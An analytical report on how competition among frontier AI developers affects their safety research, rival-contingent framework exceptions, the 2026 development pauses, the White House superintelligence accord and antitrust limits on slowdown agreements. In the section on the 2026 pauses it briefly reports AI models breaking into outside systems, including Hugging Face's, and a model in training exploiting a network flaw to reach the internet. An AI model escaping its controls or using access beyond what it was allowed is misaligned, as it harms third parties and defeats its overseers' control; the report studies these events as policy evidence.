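In more than three years, four of the nine developers in the institute's count published no safety papers that met its definition, and all four were behind the leaders. The institute's overall grades, which seven experts gave on a scale from 0 to 4.3, show a similar gap. The table compares the latest edition with those of July and December 2025.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
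|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

In the first half of 2026, the leaders' scores hardly changed, while those of most companies behind them fell. This could be because the laggards were discouraged, because they cut safety work to catch up, or because their founders never cared much about safety, as Meta's rise and xAI's fall might suggest.

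The grades partly reward openness, and four of the five lowest-scoring companies didn't answer the survey. The institute also added two measures of current harm in 2026, so a lower score needn't mean a company did less than before. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the graders are prominent critics of the industry. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

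The index began in 2024, so it can't show what effect the launch had. Its reviewers report that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier promises to pause development.

### Why before and after isn't enough

Comparing the years before and after the launch can't isolate the effect of competition, because every developer faced the launch at the same time. Conference papers on safety rose 15-fold between 2022 and 2025, with most of the growth outside the tracked safety organisations. Many of the researchers behind that growth work at universities, which don't sell chatbots and so had no competition to escape. Whatever led these researchers to do more safety research probably affected companies too.

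One likely cause of the rise is that researchers had more to study. It is hard to test whether a model deceives its developers until models can plan and keep up a pretence. Companies also had more money for safety research after the launch.

Governments also became involved. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's comparison of the frameworks also mentions guidance under the EU's AI Act and a Californian law, both from 2025. The spread of frameworks is therefore only weak evidence that developers were competing to look safe.

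Secrecy distorts the published figures in two ways. If competition leads a company to withhold more of its safety research, a count of its papers understates how much safety research it does. Safety's share of its papers will still overstate safety's share of its research if the company withholds an even larger share of its capability research. Stanford HAI reports that frontier developers are disclosing less, so both errors have probably grown.

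### A better comparison

A stronger test would compare companies that the launch threatened a lot with those it threatened only a little. Google earned more than half of its revenue from search advertising in 2022, so a chatbot that answers questions threatened its main business. Amazon and Nvidia also do AI research, but ChatGPT didn't compete with their main businesses.

For each company and each quarter, a researcher could estimate

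safety research = company's usual level + effect of the quarter + β × exposure × after

Exposure is the share of the company's revenue that the launch put at risk, and "after" is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on. The quarter effect captures anything that affected all the companies equally, such as better models to study, so β measures only the extra change at more exposed companies.

Suppose a company exposed to the threat goes from 50 safety researchers to 80, a 60% increase, while a less exposed one goes from 40 to 72, an 80% increase. Both gained safety researchers, but the comparison suggests that the threat reduced growth by 20 percentage points. Running the same test on safety's share of research staff, and on each kind of safety research, would show whether these measures responded differently.

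The method works only if the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the launch. A researcher could check whether they did before the launch, but should use an earlier cutoff for companies such as Microsoft, which knew about OpenAI's models early. If safety researchers leave a threatened company for a less threatened one, the comparison also counts them twice, as a loss and as a gain. Job adverts might be a better measure than papers, because a company that wants applicants can't keep its adverts secret.

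There are also very few companies. If three of eight were heavily exposed, there would be only 56 ways to choose the three. Even if the real three had the largest fall in safety research of any possible trio, chance alone would produce that result about 2% of the time. A less extreme result would be inconclusive.

DeepSeek's R1 provides a second shock to compare with ChatGPT's launch. The Chinese company released the open-weight reasoning model on 20 January 2025 and charged about 4% of what OpenAI charged for its comparable model, o1. R1 briefly matched the best American model that February, according to AI-Radar's *The Global AI Landscape*. This time the most exposed companies were OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to their models, while Google and Meta still earned most of their money from advertising. If exposed companies reacted the same way to both shocks, their reaction would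 be less likely to be a coincidence.

DeepSeek's release of R1 is also closer than ChatGPT's launch to competition as defined in the two-firm model. ChatGPT's launch increased rivalry, but it also raised the reward for getting ahead, because it showed how many people wanted a chatbot. R1 mainly threatened the prices that developers could charge when they were level with each other. But DeepSeek also published the model and an account of how it was trained, which made copying easier and a lead therefore less valuable.

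Yearly paper counts show no clear response to R1. Between 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's output rose from 11 to 20 and OpenAI's fell from 12 to 9, although both were heavily exposed to it. Google DeepMind's fell from 11 to 9 and Meta's from 5 to 1. Quarterly staffing data might show a pattern that these counts are too small to reveal.

### Level, share and kind

The leading developers almost certainly did more safety research after the launch. Competition may have contributed, but more money and more capable models could have caused the increase without it. Google is the most important case for separating the theories, but the evidence there conflicts because its team grew while publishing fewer papers.

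The share of developers' research that goes to safety is unknown. Safety's share of conference papers has risen, but these papers leave out most of what frontier developers do. Given how fast the companies have grown, safety's share of research at Anthropic has more likely fallen than risen, and OpenAI's broken 20% pledge suggests that it found a large share hard to sustain.

The kind of safety work changed more clearly than the amount. Developers now do more to train and test models before release and publish less about bias and harm in use. Commercial pressure probably explains part of that shift. The best evidence of a reduction caused by rivalry is in safety effort. Google sped up its reviews within weeks of the launch, and OpenAI later gave testers much less time with each model. So far, the race models fit developers' product releases better than the amount of safety research they do.

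## Do developers' safety commitments depend on what their rivals do?

Google's faster reviews and OpenAI's shorter tests suggest that developers take less care when a rival gets close. But a developer may also take more care because a rival does. Competition makes the industry safer if one company delays a model to improve its safeguards and the others follow, but more dangerous if the company gives up the delay because nobody follows.

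### The exceptions for rivals

Several developers have written exceptions into their safety frameworks that depend on what other companies do.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Otherwise, OpenAI promised to have safeguards in place before it releases a model with "High" capability, which could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier. For a model with "Critical" capability, which could create new ways of causing severe harm, it promised safeguards during development as well. Before relaxing these requirements, OpenAI promised to confirm that the risks had really changed. It also promised to announce the decision publicly, check that the change wouldn't add much to the overall danger, and stay more protective than the other developer.

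Anthropic's exception is in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026), which dropped an earlier promise to stop training if safeguards weren't ready. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company won't stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor has already released one that is as good or better. City AM reports that the exception depends on whether Anthropic believes it is in the lead. The policy's reasoning, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, is that if one company paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research.

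OpenAI's exception applies only if the rival's safeguards are worse, while Anthropic's, as the newspapers describe it, depends on how capable the rival's model is. Anthropic could therefore be free not to pause even if the rival had excellent safeguards.

A developer's promise to be careful only when it is ahead would seldom apply, because leads among frontier AI developers have been short and small. The promise matters most for a developer far ahead of its rivals, but in the race models such a developer would be careful anyway.

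Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework goes further than either. The company wrote that whether it adopts the measures at all may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, because some protect society only if everyone uses them. Meta's framework of the same month also depends on rivals, though less obviously. Meta reserved its highest risk category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and a model can't do that if a competitor's model already makes the same catastrophe possible.

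Such conditions become harder to meet as the number of developers grows. Suppose a company will hold back only if all its rivals do, and each rival independently has a 20% chance of going ahead regardless. With one rival, the company holds back 80% of the time. With two, it does so 64% of the time, and with eight, only 17%. Real developers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but one company that goes ahead regardless can still release all the others from their promises.

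Anthropic's promises to do safety research seem to depend less on rivals. Under version 3.0, it publishes a list of safety goals with target dates. One goal was to build an internal method that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as the outside researchers it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company set this goal in February with a deadline of January 2027, and met it in October. The goal has no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic can do this kind of research while still training and selling models, so keeping the promise gives up much less to rivals than pausing would.

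### The pauses of 2026

Shortly before Anthropic changed its policy in February, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Within months of the change, OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some of their work, though no law required it.

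| Step | When | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses work on its Astra model that doesn't meet new security rules | August | Its own tests of Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks and puts its largest planned run on hold | August | The Astra tests and a break-in by another OpenAI model |
| OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | September | A model in training got past network controls |
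| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Autumn | The model needed more time to meet safety standards |
| Anthropic delays training its next main model by at least six weeks | November | No incident, according to Anthropic |

The first step followed a test for dangerous abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework therefore worked roughly as intended, since the test result led the company to restrict its own work.

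The second step is harder to attribute to one cause. In July, a different OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI denied it was responding only to the break-in and said it was tightening its standards more broadly as its models improved. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, so the 2025 exception for rivals may be changed or removed.

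Anthropic's August pause probably belongs with these. The company stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks after finding that its own models had breached real systems during tests.

OpenAI's pause in September clearly followed an incident. On the 20th, a model in training used a flaw in the network's settings to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI then halted its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI groups that pause with its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra and accepts that its new requirements slow its releases. But OpenAI lost only a limited amount by holding the model back, because it had a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on sale by 17 November.

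Anthropic's delay looks most like a free choice. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote on 30 November that the company had postponed the start of pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes his main reasons as better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and "the quality of its alignment". UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers who had worked on capabilities had already moved to safety, security and related teams, and more than 100 others were following. Smaller research projects continued during the delay.

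Anthropic also held back some finished models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

Rivalry doesn't seem to have prompted any of these steps, though it might have made some of them easier. Amodei had published an essay calling for a slower pace eight days before OpenAI's September incident, and OpenAI had paused some of its work three times before Anthropic delayed its training. But the incident explains the timing of OpenAI's pause much better than the essay does, and Anthropic didn't say it was following OpenAI.

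Government pressure is also a weak explanation. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the White House met the main developers on 4 August, days before OpenAI announced its first pause, so officials may have raised the subject. In September, however, President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down much, because of competition with China, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*

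### How much did the pauses cost?

OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* in November that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, 11 days of progress is about 0.4 points and six weeks is about 1.6. Both are small compared with the uncertainty in a single model's score, but six weeks is nearly as long as the median time in the lead, about seven weeks. The companies probably lost less progress than this, since neither stopped all its research.

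*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that outsiders can't check Anthropic's delay, because only the company knew the original date and will decide when its security is good enough. The post still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because its share prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

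Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning it announced the delay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise isn't clear evidence that investors expected the delay to cost little.

The blog post also describes a longer delay, in which Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later said this had probably used up much of a lead of several months. That fits a policy of being careful when ahead. The November delay fits less well because OpenAI was then close behind. In that case, Anthropic appears to have done more than its written policy required.

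Both companies kept selling better models while calling for a slowdown, a point also made in a Washington Post report that ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* mentions. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models in the weeks before its November announcement.

### What rivals copied

The first public call to slow down that summer came from employees. By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed a statement by staff of frontier AI companies, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took up the same phrase. It had three proposals:

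- Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees.
- Democratic governments and the industry would together control the pace of development.
- The United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports.

Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that "we will do the same". Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed that the pace should be slower.

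On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four commitments. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have independent board members oversee all of this work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but didn't sign, although he had welcomed the idea of independent auditors two weeks earlier.

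The accord extended a weaker version of Amodei's first proposal to four companies besides Anthropic and OpenAI. It is weaker because an auditor who visits sees less than an evaluator who works at the company every day. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies didn't agree on a common auditor or a single way of testing. If each company picks its own auditor, it can pick a lenient one, as borrowers can with credit rating agencies.

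On 3 December, the signatories agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to aim for a first meeting of each board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Amodei reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic's evaluators had already started work by late November.

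The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can over time shape what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign them. If someone sued a developer for negligence, a court might ask why the developer had no outside auditor when its main rivals did.

Amodei's other proposals have made less progress. In September, American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency channel for AI incidents, but it still wasn't working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Companies haven't agreed on a slower pace either. OpenAI responded to Anthropic's November delay within hours by proposing shared limits on how capable AI may become, but it didn't match the delay.

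Developers have matched one another on audits more readily than on delays, because audits cost relatively little and don't slow training. Some practices may also spread through recruitment. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He offers no figures, and a recruit hoping to please Anthropic might exaggerate how much the practice mattered. Recruitment would also do more to spread practices that researchers like than pauses that delay their projects.

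Zvi Mowshowitz makes a broader objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that Anthropic has a reason to stay ahead because, as Amodei concedes, a company has the most influence over its rivals' safety practices when it leads. But staying ahead pushes those rivals to improve their models faster as well as to adopt Anthropic's safety practices.

### What antitrust law allows

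Amodei wanted the government to waive antitrust law so that developers could agree on a slower pace. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work on auditors and shared standards. Both may be right, because American law treats an agreement to slow down differently from cooperation on auditors and standards.

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering its justification. They judge most other cooperation by its effect on competition. A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement, so the Act doesn't prohibit the pause, even if its rivals then decide separately to pause too.

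| What developers might do | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
| Publish safety methods for anyone to use | Very low |
| Do safety research together | Low, if they share only what the research needs |
| Set common minimum standards for testing | Low to moderate |
| Agree to delay releases or cap the size of training runs | High |
| Jointly ask Congress to require such delays | Very low |

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 gives joint research extra protection under antitrust law. Courts must weigh the research's benefits, and companies that notify the government in advance risk only actual damages if they lose a lawsuit, instead of the usual triple damages.

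But joint research can hide an agreement to do less of it. In 1969, the US government accused the main American car makers of using a patent-sharing agreement to delay pollution-control technology. The companies settled without admitting it. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. A shared minimum for safety is much easier to defend than a shared maximum, but a minimum could become a maximum if AI developers agreed to reveal nothing beyond the results of a standard test.

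A slowdown agreement might still violate antitrust law even if developers say it protects the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety and left that question to Congress. Developers could argue that a pact on training speed differs from one on price, but the pact would still limit what they could sell. The investor Michael Burry has accused the leading companies of wanting a slowdown to hold back competitors.

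The White House accord doesn't remove this risk. The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards, and a president's approval doesn't by itself exempt companies from antitrust law. Under the Defense Production Act, however, companies can defend themselves in an antitrust case by showing that they were following a voluntary agreement the government had formally approved for national defence.

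OpenAI's November proposal could need such protection more than its earlier promise on evaluators did. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and would show that they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold. An agreement among competitors on how capable their products may be looks a lot like a limit on output. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI gave governments no specific role and didn't name anyone to check compliance.

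Amodei instead wants a federal law that would, among other things, make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with exceptions for safety and security work. Companies obeying such a law wouldn't be colluding, and none could cite a rival's haste as a reason to stop waiting.
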